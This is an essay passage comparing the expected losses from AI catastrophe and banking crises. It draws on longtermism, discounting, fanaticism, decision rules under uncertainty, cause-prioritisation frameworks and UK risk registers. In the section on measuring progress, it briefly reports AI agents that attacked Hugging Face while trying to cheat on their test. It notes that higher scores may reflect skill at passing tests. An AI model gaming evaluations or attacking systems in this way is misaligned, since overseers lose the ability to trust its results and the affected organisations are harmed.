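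Finally, a figure such as 1 in 4,000 looks more precise than it is. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* noted that, in a survey of the public that accompanied the 2022 tournament, estimates of the chance of extinction were about a million times lower when the researchers asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages. One of the institute's employees replied, in a personal capacity, that the effect was probably weaker for the tournament's participants, because most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are more fluent with probabilities. Nobody in that discussion could say how much weaker. Even a slight effect on the experts' estimates could matter, because if their 3 per cent should have been less than 2 per cent, the main figures would show a greater expected loss from finance than from AI.

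## Small probabilities, heavy tails and the far future

The break-even of about 1 in 4,000 a year counts only people alive today. Extinction would also prevent all future lives, whereas humanity has survived every banking crisis. Counting those future lives makes extinction look vastly worse, but the result then relies on multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous number.

### The argument from future lives

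Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, makes an argument with four premises:

1. The Earth will stay habitable for about another billion years and could support at least a billion people at a time. If people live for about a century, that leaves room for 10¹⁶ lives, or ten million billion.
2. A future life matters as much as an equally good life today, and the value of lives adds up.
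3. Extinction would prevent all those lives.
4. We can make extinction slightly less likely.

On these premises, cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million saves ten billion lives on average (10¹⁶ ÷ 1,000,000). That is more than the number of people alive today, so it would outweigh any benefit we could give them. Bostrom concludes that anyone acting out of impersonal concern for humanity should put reducing existential risk first.

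Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, defend a broader claim. Strong longtermism is the view that the most important feature of our actions today is their effect on the far future, which might begin a century from now. Their case has three steps:

1. The expected number of future people is vast. Their main estimate is 10²⁴, which allows for people settling other planets and for conscious computers. Their most cautious estimate, 10¹⁴, leaves both out.
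2. We can change that future predictably by affecting whether the world enters a state that lasts, such as extinction or permanent rule by an AI.
3. The best ways of doing this have far greater expected benefits than the best ways of helping people soon.

The cautious estimate requires only a 0.1 per cent chance that humanity lasts a billion years with ten billion lives per century, according to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper.

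For the third step, Greaves and MacAskill compare several projects with mosquito nets, which save about one life for every $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They assume that there is at least a 0.1 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe this century and that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would prevent at least 1 per cent of such catastrophes. Even on the cautious estimate of the number of future lives, each $100 would then save 100 lives on average, 4,000 times as many as the nets save.

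On the cautious estimate, the other projects save fewer lives than the nets. Spending $100 on finding the remaining large asteroids saves 0.00003 lives, and spending it on preparing for pandemics saves 0.02. Without space settlement or digital minds, the case therefore depends largely on AI, and Greaves and MacAskill admit that they have no hard evidence about what spending on AI achieves. That spending could save far fewer lives than they estimate and still save more than the nets. But if the chance of catastrophe were 0.001 per cent and $1 billion prevented only 0.001 per cent of catastrophes, $100 would save 0.001 lives, which is fewer than the nets save. Greaves and MacAskill consider that combination unreasonable, though they accept that others disagree.

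Some people reject Bostrom's second premise because they think an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody, and people who never exist don't miss anything. Greaves and MacAskill reply that many AI catastrophes would leave a large population in the future, perhaps ruled forever by an AI or by a dictator who controls one. Preventing such a future helps people who will exist either way. This is a good reply for takeovers of that kind, but it doesn't cover extinction.

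If all 10¹⁶ lives count, the loss from extinction is more than a million times the loss to people alive today. The annual probability of extinction at which AI's expected loss equals that of banking crises then drops from 1 in 4,000 to about 1 in 5 billion, far below any forecast of AI risk in the surveys. But the same reasoning applies to finance. If a banking crisis raised the probability of extinction by one in a million, by starting a war or weakening a government, its expected loss would rise by ten billion lives. For a longtermist, the greater threat is therefore whichever raises the probability of extinction more, and lost output hardly affects the comparison.

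### Discounting

Many economists set the discount rate with a formula named after the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey:

*r* = δ + η*g*

Here *r* is the yearly discount rate and *g* is the yearly growth of consumption. The term η (eta) measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If η is 2, doubling someone's income makes an extra dollar worth a quarter as much to them. The term δ (delta) is the yearly rate at which future wellbeing itself is discounted, for whatever reason. With η at 2, growth of 1.5 per cent and a δ of 1 per cent give a discount rate of 4 per cent, while growth of 0.5 per cent and a δ of zero give 1 per cent.

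At a discount rate of 1 per cent, $1 million of damage 100 years from now counts as about $370,000 today, compared with about $20,000 at 4 per cent.

The formula combines three reasons for discounting. One is economic growth. If our descendants are richer than we are, losing $1,000 will hurt them less. This is a sound reason to discount money, but it doesn't make their deaths matter less. Another is that people may not survive to suffer a harm or enjoy a benefit. If the chance of extinction is 0.1 per cent a year, a benefit due in a century has about a 90 per cent chance of reaching anyone, so it should count for about 90 per cent as much as the same benefit today.

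The last reason for discounting is time alone, which economists call pure time preference. At a pure rate of 4 per cent a year, one death today would count for more than 300 million deaths in 500 years. In *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992), Tyler Cowen and Derek Parfit rejected this idea, arguing that the good reasons for discounting often accompany delay but don't always. Distant harms are often less certain, for example, but a leak from buried nuclear waste could be both distant and nearly certain. We should therefore allow for uncertainty or wealth directly, since distance in time is no better a reason for ignoring a death than distance in space.

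Most philosophers agree with them, but economists are divided. Greaves and MacAskill cite a survey in which 38 per cent of economists who work on discounting accepted a zero rate of pure time preference. Strong longtermism depends on a rate at or very near zero. At a rate of 1 per cent a year, an endless future with a steady population counts for only about as much as 100 years of present life.

The best defence of a positive rate appeals to relationships. Parents are entitled to care more about their children than about strangers, so perhaps each generation is entitled to care more about the next than about remote descendants. In *'The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿'?*, Mogensen (2019) argues that this reasoning works better for decisions by the whole world than for those by individuals. Parfit had objected that weaker ties don't justify discounting grave harms, and that a rate based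 on such ties would have to fall over time, but Mogensen thinks neither objection succeeds. Greaves and MacAskill, however, doubt that partiality could justify enough discounting to defeat longtermism. We are about equally unrelated to people 10,000 and 20,000 years from now, so it is hard to see why the second group should count for much less than the first.

### The dismal theorem

Discounting shrinks distant losses, but it may not shrink them enough if they are heavy-tailed. For example, one kind of accident might cost $1 billion with a yearly chance of 1 in 10, $10 billion with a chance of 1 in 100, $100 billion with a chance of 1 in 1,000, and so on. Each size adds $100 million to the expected yearly loss, so the total depends entirely on the largest loss included.

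In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) showed how ignorance can produce a tail like this. He starts with a bell curve for how much consumption will grow or shrink over the next two centuries or so. If we knew how wide the curve was, extreme collapses would be too improbable to matter much. But we have to estimate its width from past experience, which contains few disasters, so it could be much wider than it looks. Averaging over all the possible widths gives a curve with much fatter tails.

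Weitzman then assumed that an extra dollar becomes more valuable without limit as people approach having nothing. In the tail, its value rises faster than the probability falls, so the amount we should give up now to guarantee the future one more unit of consumption is infinite. This result, the dismal theorem, holds for any finite amount of data. Weitzman proposed a limit on the loss, a sort of value of a statistical life for civilisation, rather than concluding that we should spend everything on the climate. The answer then depends heavily on that limit. He also argued that very uncertain tail probabilities deserve more attention than well-measured ones, because we cannot show that the uncertain ones are small enough to ignore.

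Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that the theorem holds only under special assumptions, namely that the tail is fat enough and that people's losses grow without limit as consumption approaches zero. The second assumption implies that we would have to pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance that it would hit us were 1 in 10²⁰. Nobody behaves like that, and Nordhaus suggested treating near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad.

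He also proposed a practical test, illustrated with building codes. Suppose planners who ignore earthquakes rarer than one a century would keep houses 100 metres from a fault. They then repeat the analysis, including rarer and rarer earthquakes. In many cases the safe distance soon levels off. Under the dismal theorem it would grow without limit, so there would be no best policy. Nordhaus looked at past collapses in consumption and found that their tail did not seem fat enough for this to happen.

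His criticism of the infinite loss is convincing, but the historical evidence is weaker. Like the record of banking crises, it comes only from survivors, so we can learn little from it about extinction. Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-tailed uncertainty in the economics of catastrophic climate change*, also maintains that not much depends on the mathematics, since other formulas could have expressed the same ideas with similar conclusions.

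Heavy tails are a problem for finance too. In *Additive Damages, Fat-Tailed Climate Dynamics, and Uncertain Discounting*, Weitzman says people learned from the 2008 crisis not to rely on thin-tailed curves. If the expected losses from finance and AI were both infinite, nobody could say which was larger. If both losses are limited, AI has the longer tail because it might kill everyone, while a financial crash on its own probably couldn't.

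### Fanaticism

Even without infinite losses, maximizing expected value can lead to fanaticism, where any chance of a large enough benefit, however small, outweighs a modest benefit that is certain. Greaves and MacAskill compare saving a thousand lives for certain with a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a thousand times as many lives on average, but taking it almost certainly means that the thousand people die and no one is saved.

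Bostrom's story *Pascal's Mugging* (2009) shows how someone could exploit this. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back a much larger reward. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger raises the offer. If Pascal thinks there is one chance in a quadrillion that the mugger will pay, a reward worth more than a quadrillion wallets makes the deal attractive. Pascal could answer that larger promises are less believable. This works only if his doubt grows at least as fast as the promises, and it is hard to explain why it always should.

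Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas showed that every way of avoiding this conclusion has a cost. Suppose you are dying, and you have a ticket that guarantees you one more year of good life. Someone offers to exchange it for a 99 per cent chance of ten years, then offers to exchange that for a 98 per cent chance of a hundred years, and so on. Every swap multiplies the prize by ten and cuts your chance by a hundredth. Each looks like a good deal, but after a thousand swaps you have only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of living past today. There are three ways to respond:

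- You can accept every swap, which is reckless.
- You can refuse at some point, which is timid. You would then have to turn down a slightly smaller chance of a prize however much larger the prize became.
- You can say that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is no better than the first. Your preferences then run in a circle, and someone could charge you a fee at every step round it.

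Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defence of Fanaticism* (2022) argues that recklessness is the least bad of these. One of his arguments is that, on many theories that reject fanaticism, whether a gamble is worth taking depends on how much good there already is in the universe. Someone choosing between charities might then need to find out how happy the ancient Egyptians were, although nothing we do can affect them. In some cases, she would have to choose one charity even though she knew she would prefer the other whatever she found out. This is a serious problem for those theories, but it does little to show that giving the mugger the wallet is sensible.

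Bradley Monton argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) that we should treat very small probabilities as zero. This deals with Pascal's mugger, but any cut-off is arbitrary, and small risks can add up. Imagine 10,000 laboratories, each with a 1 in 2 million chance of releasing a deadly virus this year. If everyone ignores risks below one in a million, no laboratory has a reason to take precautions, although the chance that at least one releases the virus is about 1 in 200. To avoid this, Monton's rule would have to apply to the laboratories' combined risk, but it is hard to say in general which risks to combine.

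### How long a rescue would last

David Thorstad, another philosopher, argues in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that these calculations overestimate the size of the future. Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ lives assumes that if humanity avoids extinction now, it will survive for a billion years. But if the risk of extinction is 20 per cent in every century, humanity has about a 1 in 5 billion chance of surviving another 10,000 years.

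In a simple model, every century has the same value, *v*, and the same risk of extinction, *r*. If we survive this century, the expected total value, including this century's, is *v*/*r*. Removing a fraction *f* of this century's risk raises our chance of surviving it by *f* × *r*, so the gain is *f* × *r* × *v*/*r*, or *f* × *v*. Removing all of this century's risk is therefore worth only one century of human life, however high the risk is.

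The gain is larger if life keeps improving. If the second century is worth twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on, the gain is *fv*/*r*. With a risk of 20 per cent a century, we could then gain at most five times the value of the present century, which the Oxford Uehiro Centre's account of the argument calls "nothing to sneeze at, but not yet astronomical". In this version, the case for reducing existential risk is weaker when the risk is higher, as Harris's *Summary* of Thorstad's paper also notes.

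Thorstad's objection does not put finance back ahead of AI. With a constant risk of 20 per cent a century, humanity can expect about five more centuries. At ten billion lives a century, that is 50 billion lives, about six times the number of people alive today. If all of them count equally, the expected loss from AI equals that from banking crises when the risk of extinction from AI is about 1 in 24,000 a year. The superforecasters' estimate of 1 in 20,500 would then put AI slightly ahead, whereas finance was well ahead when only present people counted. Superforecasters also think extinction is much less likely than 20 per cent a century, so they should expect a longer future and a larger loss from AI.

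The usual reply to Thorstad is that the present is unusually dangerous. If the risk is 20 per cent this century and 1 in 100,000 in every century afterwards, removing this century's risk is worth about 20,000 centuries instead of one. Proponents hope that humanity will spread to other planets or learn to manage its technology. Those are reasons to think the risk might fall, but not evidence that it will fall so far and stay there. Advanced AI could make the future much safer or bring more dangerous inventions sooner.

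In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), Christian Tarsney asks how far ahead we can predict the effects of our actions. Later events may cancel those effects. For example, we might prevent extinction this century, but humanity could die out in the next. If the yearly chance of a cancelling event is 1 per cent, an effect lasts 100 years on average, and if it is 1 in 10,000, the average is 10,000 years. Tarsney found that his models usually favour longtermism if we simply maximise expected value. On some plausible assumptions, however, they favour it only because of a tiny chance of an astronomically large future, such as one in which people settle the galaxy and survive for an extremely long time.

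Greaves and MacAskill agree that the effects of most actions fade, but they think extinction is an exception because humanity would almost certainly not evolve again. That is a good answer for extinction itself, but it is less convincing for attempts to prevent extinction, because people may misjudge what will help. They give the example of a medieval longtermist, who might have tried to help the far future by spreading Christianity, perhaps by force, instead of promoting science. They reply that we can only act on the evidence we have, and that work on AI safety is more likely to make AI safer than more dangerous.

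### Is AI a case of tiny probabilities?

Critics sometimes compare concern about AI to Pascal's mugging. Whether that is fair depends on which probability they have in mind.

| Event | Probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38 to 3 per cent | Median superforecaster and expert, 2022 tournament |
| $1 billion of spending prevents an AI catastrophe | At least 1 in 100,000 | Greaves and MacAskill's assumption |
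| A $10,000 donation prevents one | 1 in 10 billion | A proportional share of that $1 billion |

Most experts' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe are not tiny. Greaves and MacAskill put the risk of dying on a 35-mile cycle ride at about one in a million, and people don't consider it fanatical to wear a helmet against that risk. Even the sceptics' estimate of 0.12 per cent for an AI catastrophe is 1,200 times as large. The estimates may be wrong, but that is a different objection from saying they are too small to matter.

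A government's chance of making a difference also looks large enough to take seriously, if Greaves and MacAskill's assumption is roughly right. The comparison with the mugging is more reasonable for a single donor, whose money will almost certainly change nothing. But most people's votes will almost certainly change nothing either, and many people think they should vote anyway. If a thousand people each refuse to help because their contribution is too small to matter, they make the same mistake as the laboratories.

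Fanaticism is more of a problem for claims about the size of the future. Even a 0.01 per cent chance that humanity fills the Milky Way adds at least 10³² lives to the expected total, far more than any less ambitious scenario adds. Someone who ignores such scenarios can still worry about AI, because the deaths of the eight billion people alive today would be bad enough to justify concern.

### Choosing when nobody trusts the probabilities

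Some decision rules try to avoid using probabilities at all. Below are hypothetical losses, in trillions of dollars, for a government that can focus on banks, focus on AI, or divide its effort between them.

| Policy | Loss if AI proves safe | Loss if AI proves dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrate on banks | 1 | 100 |
| Concentrate on AI | 25 | 60 |
| Divide the effort | 8 | 70 |

If the chance that AI is dangerous is below about 19 per cent, expected loss is lowest when the effort goes to banks; if it is above about 63 per cent, when the effort goes to AI; and if it is in between, when the effort is divided between the two.

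Maximin means choosing the policy with the least bad worst case. Here the choice is always AI, because a loss of 60 is better than 70 or 100, and it would still be AI if the chance of danger were one in a billion. Maximin works even less well when no policy can rule out extinction, because every policy then has the same worst case. Bostrom points out that it then implies doing whatever would be best if the world were about to end, so we should all start "partying as if there were no tomorrow". He prefers a rule of thumb he calls maxipok: maximise the probability of any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. But applying maxipok requires the probabilities that people distrust, and under it a world with a Great Depression counts as no worse than a world without one.

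Minimax regret compares each policy with the best one for each outcome and picks the policy whose largest shortfall, or regret, is smallest. Concentrating on banks could turn out up to 40 worse than the best choice, concentrating on AI up to 24 worse, and dividing the effort up to 10 worse, so the rule picks dividing the effort. Adding a bad option can change this result. Suppose someone proposes a total ban on AI, with a loss of 90 if AI is safe and 30 if it is dangerous. The rule rejects the ban, which could turn out 89 worse than the best choice. But including the ban changes the regrets of the other policies, and the rule now picks concentrating on AI.

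Another approach is to use a range of probabilities and prefer a policy only if it does better across the whole range. This accounts for uncertainty about the probabilities, but it often doesn't identify a better policy. In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial project, the two groups' estimates of an AI catastrophe ran from 0.12 to 20 per cent. Neither concentrating on banks nor dividing the effort is better across that whole range. Greaves and MacAskill think no reasonable range is wide enough to undermine longtermism, but they are less sure of this than of their objection to any single very low estimate.

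People who dislike unknown odds might prefer to spend money on things with well-documented results, such as bank capital or mosquito nets. Greaves and MacAskill reply that an altruist should care about uncertainty in how the world turns out, rather than in how much difference she makes. We are already very uncertain about the risk of extinction, and work that reduces the risk need not add to that uncertainty.

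Robust decision-making, which researchers at the RAND Corporation helped to develop, is more practical. Analysts simulate how each policy would do in thousands of possible futures, look for one that does tolerably well in most of them, and then try to fix it where it fails. In the invented example, if a result within 10 of the best is tolerable, only the divided effort passes both if AI is safe and if it is dangerous. If the limit is 5, no policy passes. Analysts still have to choose which futures to simulate, and if they count the futures in which a policy succeeds, they are treating all the simulated futures as equally likely. The count also leaves out how bad each failure is, so a policy that works in 999 futures out of 1,000 looks very robust even if everyone dies in the other one.

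## Deciding where extra effort does the most good

The greater threat isn't always the best place to spend more money. Suppose a town loses $10 million a year to floods and $1 million to fires. It already has flood walls, and raising them would prevent only 50 cents of damage per dollar spent. Few homes have smoke alarms, and each dollar spent on alarms would prevent $5 of damage. The town should buy the alarms, even though floods do ten times as much harm.

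### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Charities often compare problems by asking how much harm a problem does (importance), how readily it yields to extra effort (tractability), and how few resources already go to it (neglectedness). Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the foundation Open Philanthropy, developed this method around 2013. A careers charity later turned it into arithmetic, which 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* sets out:

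- importance = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

When we multiply the three terms, the two percentages cancel and leave the good done per extra dollar. Suppose that solving 1 per cent of a disease would save ten lives, and that 1 per cent more spending would solve half of 1 per cent of it. If the world spends $20 million a year on the disease, another $200,000 saves five lives, or one for every $40,000. If the world spends $200 million a year, each life costs $400,000.

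Neglectedness matters because, as Feng explains, an extra unit of resources achieves more where people have invested less. Bank capital shows these diminishing returns. In the Basel Committee's models, raising capital ratios from 7 to 8 per cent cuts the chance of a crisis by as much as raising them from 8 to 10 per cent.

### What the two fields spend

Neither field has a single budget. Supervisors' salaries are only part of the cost of financial stability. Based on the Basel Committee's figures, raising bank capital ratios by one percentage point would reduce US output by about $28 billion a year.

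AI safety gets money from governments, donors and AI companies. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), one of the field's largest donors, directed over $1 billion in 2025, but that total covers all its causes, including malaria and farm animal welfare. Company spending on safety is harder to define, because training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell. A company could count most of that work as safety or almost none of it.

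We can still estimate how large the AI safety budget would have to be before the next dollar did more good in finance. We assume that 1 per cent more resources would solve the same share of either problem, and use the $28 billion as the budget for financial stability. On the superforecasters' estimate of AI risk, the expected loss from banking crises is about five times that from AI, so the next dollar does more good in AI safety as long as the field's annual budget is below a fifth of $28 billion, which is between $5 billion and $6 billion. On the experts' estimate, the limit is about $42 billion.

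So someone could agree with the superforecasters that finance is a much greater threat than AI and still give the next dollar to AI safety. The $28 billion leaves out supervisors and all the capital banks already held, and adding those would raise both limits. A generous count of what AI companies spend might exceed the lower limit. The calculation also assumes that the two problems are equally tractable, which is very hard to check.

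### What each field can show for its money

Bank reformers can measure some of their progress. Regulators know how much capital each bank holds, and economists have models that link capital to the chance of a crisis. In July 2026 the Bank of England reported that the British financial system had kept supporting the economy despite turmoil in the Middle East, and credited the resilience that banks and others had already built up. This result covers only one country in one difficult year, but it is the sort reformers had promised.

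AI safety has no accepted measure equivalent to a bank's capital ratio. Researchers can test how a model behaves, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were trying to cheat on their test. A better score could mean that a model is safer or only that it is better at passing tests. Some safety research is also meant for systems that don't exist yet.

Narrower results are easier to measure. OpenAI took eight days to notice the July attack, and an outside auditor could check whether it would now take eight hours. But nobody knows how much such an improvement would lower the chance of catastrophe.

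The Basel figures suggest how much AI safety work would have to achieve to match bank reform. Suppose a country's banks hold 8 per cent capital and each additional percentage point costs 0.09 per cent of output. The next point would cut the yearly chance of a crisis by about 0.8 percentage points. If a crisis costs 63 per cent of GDP, that cut is worth 0.5 per cent of GDP a year, more than five times its cost. Shulman and Thornley's $10 billion for AI safety would break even if it cut the risk of global catastrophe by 1 in 50,000. To match the extra capital's ratio of benefit to cost, it would have to cut the risk by about 1 in 9,000.

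That seems possible for $10 billion, but it is a guess, whereas the estimate for banks is at least based on dozens of past crises. However, many banks already hold more than 8 per cent, and another percentage point would do less for them.

### How the method can mislead

The essay *Against neglectedness* argues that 80,000 Hours gives neglectedness too much weight. One reason to give it less weight is that returns don't always diminish from the first dollar. Small sums may achieve nothing in a very neglected field. For example, an audit office with one employee may be unable to audit anybody.

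People who score problems informally can also count the same fact twice. For example, a problem may do great harm because nobody is working on it. If they score it high on both importance and neglectedness for that reason, it may rank above a problem where their money would do more good.

Multiplying averages causes a subtler error. Suppose AI is equally likely to be very dangerous and hard to control (importance 10, tractability 1) or fairly safe and easy to control (importance 2, tractability 5). The product is 10 in both cases. But if you average each factor first, you get 6 × 3 = 18, almost twice the right answer. This error is likely with AI, because one of the main reasons to think it dangerous is that it may be hard to control.

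*There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* points out that a crowded field can also contain neglected work. Thousands of people work on bank safety, but we can infer little from that about how many are checking what would happen if an AI company that serves many banks had to shut down its model. Comparing particular projects is therefore better than comparing whole fields, although there are too many projects to list them all.

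### When threats cannot be ranked one by one

The usual rule is to prevent a catastrophe if the benefit exceeds the cost. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, showed that this rule fails when projects are large enough to affect the whole economy, because paying for one leaves people with less money for the next.

In their simplest example, two catastrophes are certain to happen at a known future date, and each will halve consumption. Preventing one costs 35 per cent of consumption, both now and at that date. People would be willing to give up 40 per cent to prevent either catastrophe, so each project passes the usual test. Martin and Pindyck score each period as −1 divided by consumption, so that a loss hurts more when people are poorer:

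| Choice | Consumption now | Consumption later | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent neither | 1.00 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| Prevent one | 0.65 | 0.33 | −4.62 |
| Prevent both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

The best choice is to prevent exactly one catastrophe. After paying to prevent the first, people would give up only 33 per cent of what they have left to prevent the second, but doing so still costs 35 per cent.

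Martin and Pindyck show that dealing with the worst threat first and then seeing what else is affordable can also fail. In an example with three catastrophes, the first project has by far the highest ratio of benefit to cost, but the best policy is to fund only the other two. The only sure method is to compare every possible combination of projects.

They also tried rough numbers for seven real threats, which didn't include AI or banking crises. The results depended on how much more a loss hurts people who are already poor. With a moderate value, society should prevent a mega-virus, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods and storms, but not a climate catastrophe or earthquakes. With a higher value, it should prevent the climate catastrophe, but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes. In their figures, a climate catastrophe has a 0.4 per cent chance each year and cuts consumption by a fifth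 on average, whereas a bioterrorist attack is ten times as likely but cuts it by only about 3 per cent. AI is more like the climate catastrophe and banking crises are more like bioterrorism, so people who agree on every probability could still disagree about which to prevent.

Martin and Pindyck call their numbers speculative and say the usual rule works for small projects, as long as there aren't too many. Raising bank capital by one percentage point would cost 0.09 per cent of output, which is small, as is any AI safety programme that costs a few billion dollars. A government could assess those projects separately. It couldn't assess Jones's proposal to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP on AI risk that way, because spending that much would change what the country could afford to do about everything else.

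### Acting now or waiting to learn more

A government can also delay spending. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 billion, and there is a 20 per cent chance that the danger it guards against is real and would do $100 billion of damage. Buying it now is worthwhile because the expected damage is $20 billion. But if the government will know in five years whether the danger is real, it can wait and buy the safeguard only if needed, at an expected cost of $2 billion.

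The risk is that the harm comes first. If the danger is real, let *q* be the chance that it strikes during the five years, or that it becomes too late to install the safeguard. The expected cost of waiting, in billions of dollars, is then:

0.2 × [100*q* + 10(1 − *q*)] = 2 + 18*q*

Waiting costs less than the $10 billion needed to act now as long as *q* is below 44 per cent. If the damage would be $1 trillion, waiting makes sense only if *q* is below 4 per cent. The argument for early action on AI is therefore strongest for harms that nobody could repair, such as extinction.

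Waiting is also worthwhile only if we learn something from it. The two sides in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial project expected even one of their best questions to do little to narrow their disagreement by 2030. If they are right, a government that waits until then will face much the same choice as now, having run the risk for little benefit.

Political timing matters too. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) argues that AI policy was still flexible because the field was new, but would become more rigid as interests and public attitudes hardened. It also argues that adapting existing laws is often better than waiting for ideal ones. The history of bank regulation also suggests starting early. According to JD Supra, the final Basel III rules were due to take effect in January 2022, but regulators delayed them by a year and gave some parts another five years to come in.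 Those parts would therefore take full effect in 2028, two decades after the crisis that prompted them, even though economists understood the danger fairly well.

But early rules can be bad. A law written for today's chatbots might impose costs for years without addressing the systems that turn out to be dangerous. It makes sense to start with measures that are easy to reverse, such as collecting information, and to save expensive commitments for cases where waiting would make them impossible.

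### Dividing money between worldviews

A foundation whose staff disagree could follow its best guess or, as Coefficient Giving does, divide its money. Karnofsky (2016), in *Worldview Diversification (2016)*, observed that many comparisons between causes depend on very debatable questions, such as whether a chicken matters about as much as a person or hardly at all. The foundation now spreads its money across four worldviews, or sets of assumptions about what matters and how change happens, as explained in Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification*. One emphasises measurable gains in human wellbeing, another preventing global catastrophes, a third scientific progress, and the last includes animals.

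Coefficient Giving admits that there is a good argument against spreading its money across worldviews. Investors spread their money to avoid ruin because they don't know which share will do best, but a charity doesn't face ruin in the same way, so it can back its best guess. The foundation's main reply is that some worldviews can't be compared on a common scale. It adds that each worldview has a limited number of excellent projects, so putting all the money into one would mean funding weak projects there while strong ones elsewhere went unfunded. Working in several fields also makes it easier to change course if the evidence changes.

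The first reply is less convincing for finance and AI, because much of the disagreement about them is over facts. Two people may both want to save as many lives as possible, even if one thinks AI has a 0.1 per cent chance of killing everyone and the other thinks the chance is 20 per cent. But the argument from diminishing returns still applies to them.

Sempere (2023) argues in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* that fixed budgets lead a foundation to value the same things inconsistently. Suppose a foundation gives equal sums to bank reform and AI safety each year. This year, the last $1 million given to either cause buys two units of progress on banks or one on AI. Next year, it will buy one unit on banks or two on AI. If the foundation moves $1 million from AI to banks this year and $1 million back next year, it ends up with one more unit of each. Supporters of both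 causes should welcome that trade, but it isn't possible under fixed budgets. Sempere notes that Open Philanthropy's scheme was probably more sophisticated than the simple version.

Small donors have less reason to divide their money between fields. A gift of $100 won't fully fund the best projects in any field, and Coefficient Giving agrees that such donors can sensibly give to just one.

### Likelihood-and-impact grids

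Governments often compare threats on a grid instead. The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) covers 95 risks and scenarios, each scored from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact. Officials judge the likelihood of attacks over two years and of everything else over five, according to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). A pandemic from an unknown disease has a 5 to 25 per cent chance and the highest impact score.

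The grid is useful for emergency planning, because different disasters often require the same stockpiles and response teams, but much less so for comparing finance with AI. At 4.5 per cent a year, the chance of a banking crisis within five years is about 21 per cent. If better capital rules cut the yearly chance to 1.4 per cent, the five-year chance falls to about 7 per cent. Both five-year figures are in the 5 to 25 per cent band, so one of the most valuable reforms in banking wouldn't move the risk to a different square.

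The impact scale has a similar problem. Its top score covers every disaster above a certain size, so one that killed everyone could score no higher than a pandemic that humanity survived. If we spread the experts' 3 per cent chance of extinction from AI evenly until 2100, the five-year chance is about 0.19 per cent, just inside the lowest likelihood band.

AI isn't on the grid as a separate risk. Officials plan for the worst plausible version of each event, excluding highly unlikely extremes. They treat AI as a chronic risk, one that does gradual damage over many years, and the UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* covers it alongside climate change and new kinds of financial system. When a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include loss of control of AI, the minister, Dan Jarvis, replied in February 2026 that the science and technology department's separate AI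 risk register already included it (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

The register can treat financial risks narrowly too. The Cabinet Office's *Malicious attack*, from an earlier edition, describes a cyberattack that shuts down, for at least a week, one company in the system that processes payments and trades. That would be serious, but very different from the 2008 financial crisis.

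### Agreeing on measures without agreeing on reasons

People can also support the same policy for different reasons. Stix and Maas call this an "incompletely theorized agreement", a term from constitutional law. They recommend it when a disagreement is unlikely to end soon and the practical problem is urgent. For example, the countries behind the Universal Declaration of Human Rights could accept a list of rights without agreeing on where rights come from.

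Stix and Maas suggest that AI researchers who worry about present harms and those who worry about future systems could both support rules against AI-generated disinformation or limits on military AI. They also describe how scientists in the 1950s and 1960s united against anti-ballistic missile systems. The scientists largely agreed on what they wanted governments to do, and their influence helped bring about the 1972 treaty.

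Stix and Maas acknowledge that the approach has drawbacks. An agreement may break down when circumstances change, because nobody has worked out its limits. Agreeing too early can also cut short a debate that might have produced a better policy. Worst of all, the parties may agree only on a phrase such as "responsible AI", which ends the argument without settling what anyone should do. They can avoid this by agreeing on something specific enough to check.

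### One measure for both aims

Supervising the AI companies that banks rely on could serve both aims. Insurance Journal's *UK Firms Should Take Steps to Limit Risks From Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the British finance ministry, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority warned that the best AI models could already do more in cyberspace than a skilled human, faster and at lower cost. British law lets the government designate an outside company as a critical third party, which allows financial regulators to supervise the services it provides to financial firms. But City AM's *UK financial system exposed to ‘serious harm’ from AI risks* reports that more than a year after the government gained this power, ministers told a parliamentary committee that they had not designated any technology giants. The committee wanted them to designate the major AI and cloud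 providers by the end of 2026.

Banks have an incentive to prepare for attacks and outages because their own losses could be large. The UK Government cites modelling by the accounting firm KPMG in which a large financial firm's ransomware losses approach £466 million in a 1-in-100 case. But this incentive is too weak, because a firm has little reason to count the losses that its failure would cause to others.

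Regulators could require designated AI companies to report serious incidents within three days, and banks to practise working for a week without their AI models. People who care mainly about finance would support this because many banks could otherwise fail to make payments at the same time. An outside body would also learn early when models go wrong, so people who care mainly about AI would support it too.

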